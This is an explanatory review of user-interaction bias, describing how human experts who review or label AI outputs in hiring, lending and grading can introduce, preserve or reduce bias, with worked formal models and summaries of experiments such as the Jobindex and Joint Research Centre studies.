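# User-interaction bias: how experts who work with AI systems can introduce new bias

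## What user-interaction bias is and where experts enter the loop

User-interaction bias is systematic distortion that enters an AI system or its results through what its users choose, enter, label or click. For example, a model ranks two hundred job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top thirty, moves four people up and three down, and sends the list to the employer. The software stores her changes. When the vendor next trains the model, it uses the candidates she promoted as examples of good matches and those she demoted as examples of poor ones. The next ranking should be better if she based her changes on skill, but if she based them on age, it may favour younger applicants even though the first ranking did not and nobody at the vendor intended the change.

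This arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the system's operation by approving, changing or labelling its outputs. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call a typical definition so vague that it is practically meaningless. They also argue that most deployed decision systems contain no loop, because the person's decision is never fed back to the model. The recruiter's decisions are fed back, so she affects people twice, through the list she sends today and through the model that ranks next year's applicants.

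### Two senses of bias

In statistics, bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), Special Publication 1270 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts it with random error, which can distort a single result but balances out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, while one that reads up to two kilos too high or too low at random is only noisy. Social bias is favoring or disfavoring people because of their race, gender, age, class or a similar trait, and it often takes the form of a stereotype.

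Statistical bias and social bias can each occur without the other. A recruiter who scores every applicant ten points too high is statistically biased but treats no group worse. A model that perfectly predicts whom a firm's managers will hire has no statistical bias as a forecast, but it will reproduce any prejudice the managers had. Researchers usually look for social bias by measuring disparities, which are differences between groups in decisions or error rates. A disparity is evidence of social bias but doesn't prove it, because the groups may also differ in something the job really requires.

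According to the NIST glossary, user interaction bias arises when a user "imposes their own self-selected biases and behavior during interaction with data, output, results". Schwartz and colleagues credit the term to a 2018 article on bias on the web by the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) credits the same article and gives the bias two sources, the user interface and the user's own behaviour. The original users were people clicking on search results and recommendations, and neither definition mentions a professional whose job is to check the machine. The mechanism still applies reasonably well to doctors, judges and recruiters, because what they do also becomes part of the result. A caseworker's choice has higher stakes than a web user's click, which is one among millions, because it settles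 somebody's case.

### Three points of entry

The most obvious way experts can introduce bias is through their decisions to accept a model's recommendation or depart from it, which is called an override. An observer can learn very little from a single override, because the bias lies in the pattern. For example, a loan officer who reconsiders rejected applicants only if they come from her own town may be right about every one of them and still skew the bank's lending. The size of the skew depends on how often she overrides the model and for whom.

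Bias can also enter through the label. Much training data is labeled by annotators, and to save time a model often suggests a label for the annotator to confirm or correct. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) classifies the distortion that annotators introduce as "user to data" bias, and the distortion that a model's output introduces in people as "algorithm to user" bias. With suggested labels, both happen at once. For example, when a photo site suggests tags, people pick from the suggestions and type fewer tags of their own, so the site collects less and less information that its model did not already contain. Mehrabi and colleagues describe the general case as a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions affect the data for its next version. A bad label can therefore harm more people than a reviewer's bad decision about one person, because it can affect everyone the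 next version scores.

The third entry point is the interface, which determines what reviewers see, in what order, and what happens if they do nothing. Mehrabi and colleagues list two such effects, presentation bias, which arises because people can't click on what they don't see, and ranking bias, which arises because they click most on what is at the top. For decision systems, Wilson and colleagues also ask whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human's own view, and whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or waits for an instruction.

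Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how much such choices matter. They gave 290 people sets of sixteen words and asked whether a given theme was present in each. Some worked unaided, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence with no recommendation. The analysis used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell a real theme from a false one (sensitivity, *d′*) from how much evidence they demand before they say yes (the criterion, *c*):

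*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of real themes a person spots, *F* is the share of absent themes she wrongly reports, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. An invented example shows why it is useful to separate *d′* from *c*. Two recruiters each assess 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants. One accepts 70 of the qualified and 10 of the unqualified, and the other accepts 90 and 30. Both are right 160 times out of 200 and both have a *d′* of about 1.8, but *c* is +0.38 for the cautious recruiter and −0.38 for the generous one. Most of the cautious recruiter's mistakes are rejections of qualified applicants, while most of the generous recruiter's are acceptances of unqualified ones.

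In the experiment, a bare recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with unaided work, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The tools without a recommendation made no reliable difference. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, so an employer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. Unaided participants were very cautious, so demanding less evidence was not obviously worse, but the screen still caused the change. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ, which Benk and Miller take to mean that experts are just as susceptible. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, however, so this is weak evidence about professionals at work.

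### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. For example, a driver might follow the satnav into a street that she can see is closed. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the person keeps formal authority, so people who have the right to refuse the machine's advice may not use it.

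Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. For example, someone whose weather app missed one storm might go back to asking a neighbour who has missed several. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose title includes the phrase "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err".

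Selective adherence means following AI advice when it fits one's prior views or stereotypes and overriding it when it does not. For example, a father who thinks boys are better at mathematics lets a learning app move his son up a level but questions the same advice about his daughter. *Beyond Isolation* (Von Felten, 2025) cites a study in which psychologists accepted an AI's triage advice more readily when it agreed with their own judgement. This alone is weak evidence of bias, since agreement between two sources is a fair reason for confidence. The problem arises when people accept advice because it agrees with a stereotype.

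Anchoring is the tendency for a person's estimate to be drawn toward a number or label they saw first. House buyers who have read the asking price tend to value the house near it. People adjust away from the anchor, but too little. A teacher who sees a machine's grade of 62 before she reads the essay is therefore likely to give a grade closer to 62 than she otherwise would.

Carry-over means that a model's bias persists in a person's own judgements after they stop using the model, as when a driver keeps taking the satnav's usual routes with the phone switched off. The closest evidence here is an experiment by Glickman and Sharot. According to von Felten's summary, a generative AI system over-represented white men as financial managers, and its users then made more biased judgements than they had before. Accurate advice improved people's judgement. If the bias does last, an employer that withdraws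 a faulty model will still have reviewers who are more biased than they were before using it.

### Experts in the loop

Schwartz and colleagues doubt that expertise protects against user-interaction bias. The experts they describe know their field but seldom the model. A physician who uses a diagnostic system, for example, rarely had a hand in designing it and may know little about data science. Such experts can rely on the system to relieve the pressure of making a judgement that feels subjective, because a score looks more objective than an opinion. They can also, without noticing, use that apparent objectivity "as cover, or even justification" for implicit biases, meaning unconscious attitudes that they already held. A manager with doubts about older applicants, for instance, never has to voice them once the software has given one a low score. Developers, in turn, may overestimate how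 well the experts' own methods have been validated, and each group then mistakes the other for the safeguard.

Schwartz and colleagues base this account on a literature review, a workshop and public comments, not on an experiment of their own. They say that much of the research on people working with automation predates the wide use of machine learning. Their claim about cover is best read as a testable hypothesis, which implies that experts will follow low scores more consistently for some groups than for others.

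There is still a good case for human review. A model can't use information missing from its data, while a recruiter may know that the gap in an applicant's CV began when the town's main employer closed. Schwartz and colleagues themselves report that machine-learning models tend to behave unexpectedly poorly in real settings without constraints supplied by human operators. A reviewer with the power to override can stop an error before it reaches anyone. She can also explain a decision, hear an appeal and answer for the outcome. Lawmakers rely on this, and the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight. Accountability is the weakest part of the case, because a reviewer with one minute per case can do little more than put her name to the system's decision. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies, who argues that they let agencies adopt flawed algorithms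 and escape blame for the harm.

### Telling added bias from inherited bias

When an expert reviews a model's output and the final decisions treat two groups differently, the bias may come from the model, the expert or the way they interact. Suppose a model shortlists 40% of the men and 30% of the women among equally qualified applicants. If the final list has the same ten-point gap, the expert left the model's bias in place. If the gap is fifteen points, she added five, and if it is six, she removed four. The remedy depends on the source, since retraining the model won't change the expert's habits. The net change in the gap can also hide new bias, because she may correct some of the model's errors and introduce others of the same size.

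Separating these possibilities takes three measurements on comparable cases: the model alone, the human alone, and both together. Comparing the joint decisions with the model's shows what the reviewer changed, and comparing them with the human's shows how the model's presence affected her. If the same reviewers produce the fifteen-point gap without any model, they already had the habit. If they produce a gap of only five points, the combination has created a larger disparity than either had alone, and selective adherence is a possible cause.

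*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another, so observing behavior alone does not show whether a user is biased. A recruiter who seldom moves older applicants up a ranking may be prejudiced, or the ranking may already have the strong older applicants at the top. The results a person and an AI produce together also cannot be worked out from the results each produces alone. Wilson and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, covering more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was the stronger of the two and raised it when it was not. The meta-analysis covered performance, so disparities need to be measured separately.

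Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, made the three-way comparison at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, using 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed over 27 months. For each job, the recruiter could look through a list of AI-recommended candidates or skip it and search by hand. Names, photos and gender were hidden either way. They measured the rate at which women in the CV database were chosen, divided by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

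| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top picks, all jobs) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone (list skipped) | 0.813 |
| Recruiters and AI together | 0.854 |

Recruiters reduced the bias in this case. The strongest evidence comes from the 37,070 jobs where they consulted the AI's list. The AI's top picks scored 0.710, while the candidates recruiters ended up contacting for the same jobs scored 0.854. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI's low score stems from choices recruiters made when they still saw names and photos. This is a guess, but if it is correct, it would be an instance of the feedback loop in the opening example.

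Their further conclusion, that recruiters with AI are fairer than recruiters without it, is less well supported. They report a difference of 0.063, but the figures in their table give 0.041. Recruiters also decided which jobs to use the list for, often by difficulty and industry. Because the ratio compares the chosen candidates with everyone in the database, a batch of vacancies for electricians will lower it however fairly the recruiter chooses. If the AI's top picks scored 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters consulted the list and 0.699 on all jobs, they must have scored roughly 0.68 on the rest. The two sets of jobs therefore seem to have differed by about 0.03 before recruiters chose any candidates, which could account for most of the 0.041. Randomly assigning jobs to be filled with or without the list would show how much of the difference remains.

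## Formal models of how human corrections change a system's bias

Jobindex's recruiters narrowed the gender gap in their AI's picks, but simple arithmetic shows how reviewers could open a gap where the model had none. In a formal model, researchers describe a reviewer with a few numbers, such as how often she overturns a rejection, and calculate the effect on the results. These models can't show how common a habit is, but they can show how much damage a slight habit can do and which measurements would miss it.

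### Unequal overrides

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 equally qualified people from group B apply for a training programme, and the model recommends 400 from each. In group A, reviewers reject 5% of the people the model recommended and accept 10% of the people it rejected. In group B, they reject 10% of those recommended and accept 5% of those rejected.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
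| Model recommends | 400 | 400 |
| Reviewers reject | −20 | −40 |
| Reviewers rescue | +60 | +30 |
| Final places | 440 | 390 |

Reviewers changed 150 of the 2,000 decisions, or 7.5%. They made a similar number of overrides in each group, 80 in group A and 70 in group B, but 75% of those in group A helped the applicant, compared with 43% in group B. A manager who saw only the 92.5% agreement rate might therefore underestimate the reviewers' effect, and counting overrides by group wouldn't help much.

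More generally, if the model recommends a share *m* of a group, and reviewers reject a share *r* of those people and rescue a share *s* of the rest, the final share is

*m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)*s*

Rescues matter most when *m* is small, because there are more people to rescue. If the model had recommended only 100 from each group and the reviewers had kept the same habits, the final numbers would have been 185 and 135. The gap would still have been 50 places, but group B's chance of a place would have dropped from 89% of group A's to 73%. The same habits therefore do relatively more harm in a very selective process.

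All this assumes the groups are equally qualified. Checking whether the reviewers' changes were justified would require comparing the decisions with how people later performed.

### Anchored labels and feedback loops

Overrides also affect later applicants if the system learns from them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop and distinguishes it from an outcome feedback loop, in which the decision changes the outcome that later becomes training data. For example, when a model predicts an infection, a doctor may prevent it by treating the patient early, and the record will then show that the patient never got ill. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) warns of this effect when clinicians act on an imperfect model.

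Suggested labels create a model feedback loop, and a short equation describes it. Suppose annotators rate the damage to cars in photographs from 0 to 100, and a model suggests a rating first. Because of anchoring, the rating they enter is a mixture:

label = (1 − *w*) × annotator's own view + *w* × model's suggestion

The weight *w* is the strength of the anchoring. At 0 the annotator ignores the suggestion, and at 1 she copies it. Let *e* be the model's error and *b* the annotator's own bias, both in points above or below the correct rating. If the developer retrains the model on these labels, its next error is

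*e*′ = (1 − *w*)*b* + *we*

Suppose *w* = 0.8 and a model rates damage 10 points too high. If the annotators are unbiased (*b* = 0), the error roughly halves in three rounds of retraining, falling to 8, 6.4 and then 5.1. If they rate damage 4 points too low (*b* = −4), the error falls faster at first, to 7.2, 5.0 and 3.2, but it passes zero in the sixth round and eventually settles at −4. Auditors who checked the model in the sixth round would find an error of only −0.3 and might credit the annotators with fixing it, although further retraining would keep moving the model toward the annotators' own bias.

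After *n* rounds of correction, the error is *b* + *w*ⁿ(*e* − *b*), where *e* is the model's initial error, *b* is the annotators' bias, and *w* is how strongly they anchor on the model's output. If *w* is below 1, the second term shrinks to zero and the error approaches the annotators' bias, more slowly when anchoring is stronger. In the long run, correction helps if the annotators are less biased than the model was initially.

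Anchoring also makes the model look better than it is. An unbiased annotator thinks the model's first suggestion is 10 points too high but lowers it by only 2. A developer who compares suggestions with final labels therefore sees one fifth of the real disagreement. If he counts a suggestion as correct when it is within 3 points of the label, a model that is wrong by 10 points on every photograph scores 100%.

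Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, reach a similar result for repeated learning in general. When people use predictions heavily and follow them closely, the measured errors can shrink toward zero because the data increasingly contain the model's own predictions. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that feedback data can distort the evaluation as well as the model if developers add them to the test set.

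A partial solution is to test the model on photographs that people rated without seeing its suggestions. This removes the anchoring but can't detect a bias that the raters share with the annotators. Unbiased raters would find the model's full initial error of 10 points. Raters with the annotators' bias of −4 would find an error of 14 points at the start and none at the end, when the model is actually 4 points too low.

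The equation assumes that the model fits its labels exactly, that it trains only on new labels, and that *w* and *b* stay the same. The second assumption matters a lot. If correct labels from another source make up half of every training set, the error in the *b* = −4 case ends at about −0.7.

The assumption that *w* is constant is also doubtful. The value of 0.8 is only illustrative, and experiments on annotators are needed to measure *w*. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), which studies a tool that shows annotators where a model is unsure, warns that they may stop inspecting unflagged predictions. In that case, *w* is highest where the model is most confident, so its confident mistakes last longest. With *w* = 0.95, a 10-point error is still 8.6 points after three rounds. The paper also describes how the loop can help when better labels produce a more accurate model and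 make the next round of review more effective.

In this equation, a bias can't grow without limit, because the error always stays between *e* and *b*. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports something similar for language models. When each cycle trained a fresh model to imitate the previous one's output, traits mostly failed to grow, because imitation is imperfect. They did grow in a setup that kept training the same model to behave more like its predecessor and less like the original. According to the paper, a provider could easily amplify a trait such as exaggerated positivity by repeatedly updating a model on user feedback that rewards it. This is likely because such feedback rewards more of the trait without setting a target, so there is no equivalent of *b* at which the process would stop.

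### The selective labels problem

In many systems nobody can compare every decision with the truth. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him, so the known outcomes depend on earlier human decisions and are not a random sample. A bank likewise never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Medical researchers have long known a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only the patients whom doctors select for a definitive test have a confirmed diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to a 1983 article by Begg and Greenes.

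The bank's records therefore show only some of a reviewer's mistakes. If she approves a borrower whom the model rejected and he defaults, the bank records the default. But if she rejects a good borrower whom the model recommended, nobody learns that he would have repaid, so she can reject people unfairly for years without a recorded error.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method avoids part of this problem by using differences between decision-makers. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. Outcomes are known for all 90 defendants the lenient judge released. Researchers can treat the ten whom an algorithm rates riskiest as detained, then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 the strict judge released.

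De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments for a skewed sample often fail when experts' decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the data contain everything the experts knew. If experts always reject a certain kind of case, there are no outcomes from such cases to give extra weight to. When a judge has information that the algorithm lacks, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can put only upper and lower bounds on the algorithm's performance without further assumptions.

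Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give a small example in which retraining strengthens a model's bias. Put in terms of a lender, nine tenths of the applicants are tenants, one tenth are homeowners, and all of them would repay. The model is so simple that it can raise its score for one group only by lowering it for the other. It starts with a slight preference for homeowners, so it accepts only them, and they all repay. Retraining on those loans strengthens the preference as far as the model's settings allow, whereas retraining on data from all applicants would have removed it. They propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data and assuming the worst case within a plausible range of repayment rates.

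A loan officer could also break this loop with overrides. If she approved more than one in nine of the rejected tenants, the repaid loans to tenants would outnumber those to homeowners, and retraining would eliminate the preference. Her approvals would add repayment outcomes that the model's rejections keep out of the data, which is a good argument for human review that doesn't depend on the officer's wisdom. However, if she approved none of the rejected tenants, her overrides would leave the loop unchanged.

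Missing outcomes can also push a model in the opposite direction from the human's bias. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that the direction depends on what the model learns to predict. Imagine white and Black applicants with identical CVs. In each group, a third interview strongly and have a 90% chance of doing the job well, a third interview fairly well and have a 60% chance, and a third interview badly and have a 30% chance. The average is 60% for both groups. The manager hires white applicants with strong or fair interviews but only Black applicants with strong ones, and he doesn't record the interviews. A model trained on his data would produce these predictions:

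| What the model learns to predict | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Good performance, among people he hired | 75% | 90% |
| Whether he hires the person | 67% | 33% |
| Good performance, counting everyone he rejected as a failure | 50% | 30% |

The first model favours Black applicants because the employer held them to a higher standard, so those he hired did better. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The other two models inherit the employer's bias. A system that treats a recruiter's promotions and demotions as examples of good and poor matches is like these two, so it will inherit the recruiter's bias.

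They tested the theory on New York police records of more than 350,000 searches. They deleted some of the searches to simulate officers with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the bias increased, a model trained on whether searches found contraband rated fewer African Americans as high-risk, while the two alternatives rated more as high-risk.

Bias reversal doesn't make the predictions accurate, since 75% and 90% are both too high. It happens only if the manager's unrecorded impressions are informative and the outcome is measured fairly. A manager who is prejudiced when he hires may well be prejudiced when he rates performance, and then the first model could learn his bias too.

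### Khan's argument about precise predictions

Even with an unbiased model and no retraining, a better model can lead to more discrimination. Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, considers a lender that replaces noisy predictions of default with more precise ones. Both are right on average, and the true risks have the same distribution in both groups. The loan officers, however, add a fixed penalty *μ* to the predicted risk of minority applicants:

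score = *μ* (minority applicants only) + true risk + noise

They refuse the loan if the score is above a cutoff *λ*. With a cutoff of 50% and a penalty of 10 points, minority applicants need a predicted risk below 40%. Khan calls those with a true risk between 40% and 50% expected victims of bias. With perfect predictions, they would be refused the loan, while white applicants with the same risk would get it. With noisy predictions, some of them still get the loan. For example, an applicant whose true risk is 45% may get a prediction of 38%, which is low enough even after the penalty. Khan describes such people as "saved by randomness", and there are fewer of them when the model is more precise.

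The effect can be large. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points. Among applicants with a true risk of 45%, officers approve 60% of white applicants and 40% of minority applicants. If the new model cuts the noise to 5 points, they approve 84% and 16%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 68. Applicants with a true risk of 30% are below both cutoffs, so they are rejected mainly because of errors, and the same cut in noise shrinks their gap from 15 points to 2.

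Total discrimination can therefore rise or fall, depending on how applicants' risks are distributed around the cutoff. If true risks follow a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of about 17 points, one of the cases Khan examines, the same improvement in the model raises the overall gap from 15 points to 22. If the lender sets a much stricter cutoff of 25%, fewer applicants are near it and the gap falls from 8 points to 5. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the cutoff is in the middle, the two effects nearly cancel out.

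Khan argues that an auditor who compared approvals before and after the change might see discrimination rise and conclude that the new model was biased. Retraining the model would not help, because the bias comes from the officers. The lender would do better to limit their discretion.

The model's weak point is its fixed penalty. Officers who knew that the new predictions were better might rely on them more and on their prejudices less. Khan replies that officers often can't see how a prediction system works, aren't told how accurate it is, and get little feedback on their decisions. That is plausible for the first months after a new system arrives, and Khan presents his model as a short-run one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tests the related prediction that biased overseers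 will use even fair advice to serve their own preferences.

### When human review reduces bias

Reviewers can reduce a disparity without knowing which group the model underrates. If they reject a share *r* of the people the model recommends and rescue a share *s* of those it doesn't, at the same rates in both groups, they multiply the model's gap by (1 − *r* − *s*). Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the model recommends 400 from group A and 300 from group B, and reviewers reject 5% and rescue 10% in each. The final numbers are 440 and 355, so the gap falls from 100 to 85. Even random overrides would have this effect, but they would also replace some good choices with bad ones. To close the gap completely, reviewers have to rescue relatively more people from the group the model underrates.

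What the model shows them also matters. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, analyse a reviewer who is willing to learn but starts with a false belief. Say a teacher thinks boys are 10 points better at mathematics than girls, when there is no difference. A model that ignores gender gives her one average for all pupils. She adjusts her estimates for boys and girls by the same amount, and the 10-point difference remains. If the model gives her separate averages, the difference in her estimates becomes a weighted average of the one she believed in and the true one. The weight on her belief is

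*σ*² / (*σ*² + ½*nτ*²)

Here *σ* is the spread of individual scores, *n* is the number of past pupils in the data (half of them girls), and *τ* is how unsure she was about each group's average. With *σ* = 10, *τ* = 5 and 24 past pupils, the weight is one quarter, so the difference falls to 2.5 points.

Removing gender or race from a model can therefore leave the reviewer's bias unchanged, even though it removes the disparity from the model's own predictions. Khan's loan officers are in a similar position, because the predictions they see do not use race and provide no evidence against the penalty.

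Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people recruited online guessed strangers' scores on a mathematics test. Participants who saw averages for men and women combined guessed that women had done worse, although women had done better. Those who saw separate averages guessed about the same score for men and women. This supports giving reviewers information by group, but it is weaker support for the model, because participants who saw combined averages rated men and women of similar age and education about equally. They seem to have misjudged how education relates to scores for each gender, rather than believed that a woman would do worse than a man with the same profile.

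In most of these models the reviewer's habits are fixed. The models also leave out fatigue, fear of blame and the chance that colleagues or applicants will object. Carry-over may be the most serious omission for labelling, because it would change the annotator's own view. Suppose that annotators start out unbiased and *w* is 0.8, as before, but in every round their own view also moves 5% of the way toward the model's suggestion. The model's 10-point error then doesn't fade to zero, because model and annotators converge on an error of 2 points and agree on every photograph.

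## Experiments on hiring, lending and grading decisions

Experiments let researchers measure the reviewing habits that they have to assume in formal models, by showing many people the same case and varying only the advice. Several teams have done this for hiring, lending and grading, and their results seem to conflict. Some participants deferred to an AI that was plainly wrong or biased, while others ignored AI advice that would have earned them money.

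### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants. Half worked in human resources and half in retail banking. Gaudeul and colleagues published the results in a conference paper, and *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account.

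The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks a few months earlier. In the first, which stood for a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and got 61 right on average. In the second, which stood for a loan, they borrowed 100 points that grew to 300 and decided how much to repay. They could keep everything, but on average they repaid 108.

The researchers used these results to train four models, a "fair" one and a "generic" one for each sector. Each model predicted whether an applicant would perform in the top 30%. All four were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and used age, education, income and an "interview score" based on a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The generic models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The generic models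 had an accuracy of about 91%, compared with 85% for the fair models.

"Fair" therefore meant only that the model's inputs excluded gender and nationality. Both fair models favoured applicants with high incomes, so they could still put women at a disadvantage if women earned less. The main analysis wouldn't reveal this, because it compares men and women with similar incomes.

Before choosing anyone, the professionals stated how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% called gender irrelevant. Each professional then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third of the professionals worked without AI. The others saw a grade from −− to ++ for each characteristic and an overall grade, produced by either the fair or the generic model.

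HR professionals earned 4 points for every correct sum by one of the people they hired, minus a wage of 100 points. Bankers received the amount one of their borrowers repaid. At €4.30 per 100 points, the average payment was €6.00 for HR professionals and €4.40 for bankers.

| Average result of the chosen applicants | HR (correct sums) | Banking (points repaid) |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
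| Professionals with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Fair AI's recommendations | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI's recommendations | 64.8 | 119.8 |

The professionals did no better than chance, and access to an AI didn't help them. They made little use of it. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The models had been trained on data from these same applicants, so the table may exaggerate how much better the AI would have done.

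The professionals followed the fair and the generic AI equally often. This result is not very informative, because their reliance was so close to chance that there was little room for a difference.

Small shifts in individual choices still changed which groups benefited. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. In the longer report's regression, a woman had about a 54% chance of being picked over an otherwise similar man. This preference appeared in HR but not in banking. It disappeared with the fair AI and reversed to favour men with the generic AI. The longer report describes this reversal more cautiously and finds it mainly among male professionals.

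The results for nationality were different. Without AI, German professionals picked the German in roughly 56% of comparable pairs, while Italian professionals chose Germans and Italians about equally often. The generic AI increased the bias against Italians. The fair AI did not change the German professionals' bias, even though its grades ignored nationality.

The researchers told users of the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also showed these users a table of the AI's preferences, which listed "male" as highly important. They told users of the fair AI that relying on it would keep them from discriminating. Afterwards, the two groups rated their AIs as equally fair.

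The notice didn't prevent the tilt against women, but it may still have had some effect. Everyone who used the generic AI received the notice, so nobody knows whether they would have followed the AI more without it. The generic AI's recommendations also paid better, which may have offset the notice's effect. To measure what a warning does, a trial needs a group that uses the same AI without the warning.

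### Preferences and overrides

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its advice matched their preferences. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary by the unit that ran the study, says more strongly that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences.

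The data show only that professionals tended to choose the types of applicant they had said they preferred, and that this tendency was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Suppose a manager choosing between a man and a woman picks the man 60% of the time without advice, and an AI recommendation raises either applicant's chance by 5 points. He would then choose a recommended man 65% of the time and a recommended woman 45% of the time. He would follow the AI more often when it agreed with his preference, even though its advice moved him by the same 5 points in both cases and he would favour men just as much without it.

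If professionals had given the generic AI more weight when it agreed with them, those who preferred men would have moved further towards men than those who preferred women. Personal preferences would then have had more influence with the generic AI, but they didn't. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against selective adherence in the sense of giving agreeable advice extra weight. The longer report contradicts itself on a related question. It first states that the generic AI's bias against Italian applicants affected Italian professionals more than German ones, and later states the opposite.

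The measure of preferences is also doubtful for gender. Based on the whole sample's answers, about 51% of professionals in the group without AI would be expected to lean towards men, but the group's choices leaned towards women. One regression for this group found no link between professionals' stated gender preferences and their choices.

There is stronger evidence for another part of the conclusion, that human review can make the result more biased than the model's recommendations. German professionals, for example, favoured Germans although the AI was neutral. With the fair AI, men and women had about equal chances on average, but an applicant's chances still depended on who reviewed the application.

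The influence of preferences stayed steady, which also goes against Khan's prediction that better forecasts can help biased officers discriminate more precisely. But this was a weak test, because Khan's officers rely on the forecasts and these professionals barely used them.

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Many said they would follow their company's instructions even if the instructions favoured certain groups. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one German banker. Most didn't know whether their employer had any procedure for preventing discrimination by AI. They trusted AI to process data but doubted that it could judge an interview, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. They also wanted to learn how their choices had turned out, which they never found out while they were choosing.

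These interviews can't explain the choices of 1,411 people, and the professionals had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. The interviews do suggest that employers can cause bias by telling staff whom to prefer, which the experiment didn't include. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends changes to organisations as well as to models, including guidelines on overriding the AI and regular checks of final decisions.

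### Harsh and lenient marks

The professionals in the Commission's experiment often had no way to tell which applicant was better, whereas Greek teachers in a more recent experiment had the information they needed to find the right mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers to review a student's exercise in their own subject. Each exercise had five parts and came with a checklist showing which parts were correct. The teachers also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

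Some teachers graded a student who had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the suggested mark of 5 was harsh. Others graded a student who had one correct answer and deserved a 2, so the 5 was lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether the suggested mark supposedly came from a colleague or an AI. Each teacher then gave her own mark. The "grading fairness gap" is the distance between her mark and the correct one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

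| Average gap, in points | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The gap for harsh marks was 22% larger with the AI label. This headline figure, equal to 0.30 points, comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their age, subject and usual leniency. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to +0.41 points, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks remains possible. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

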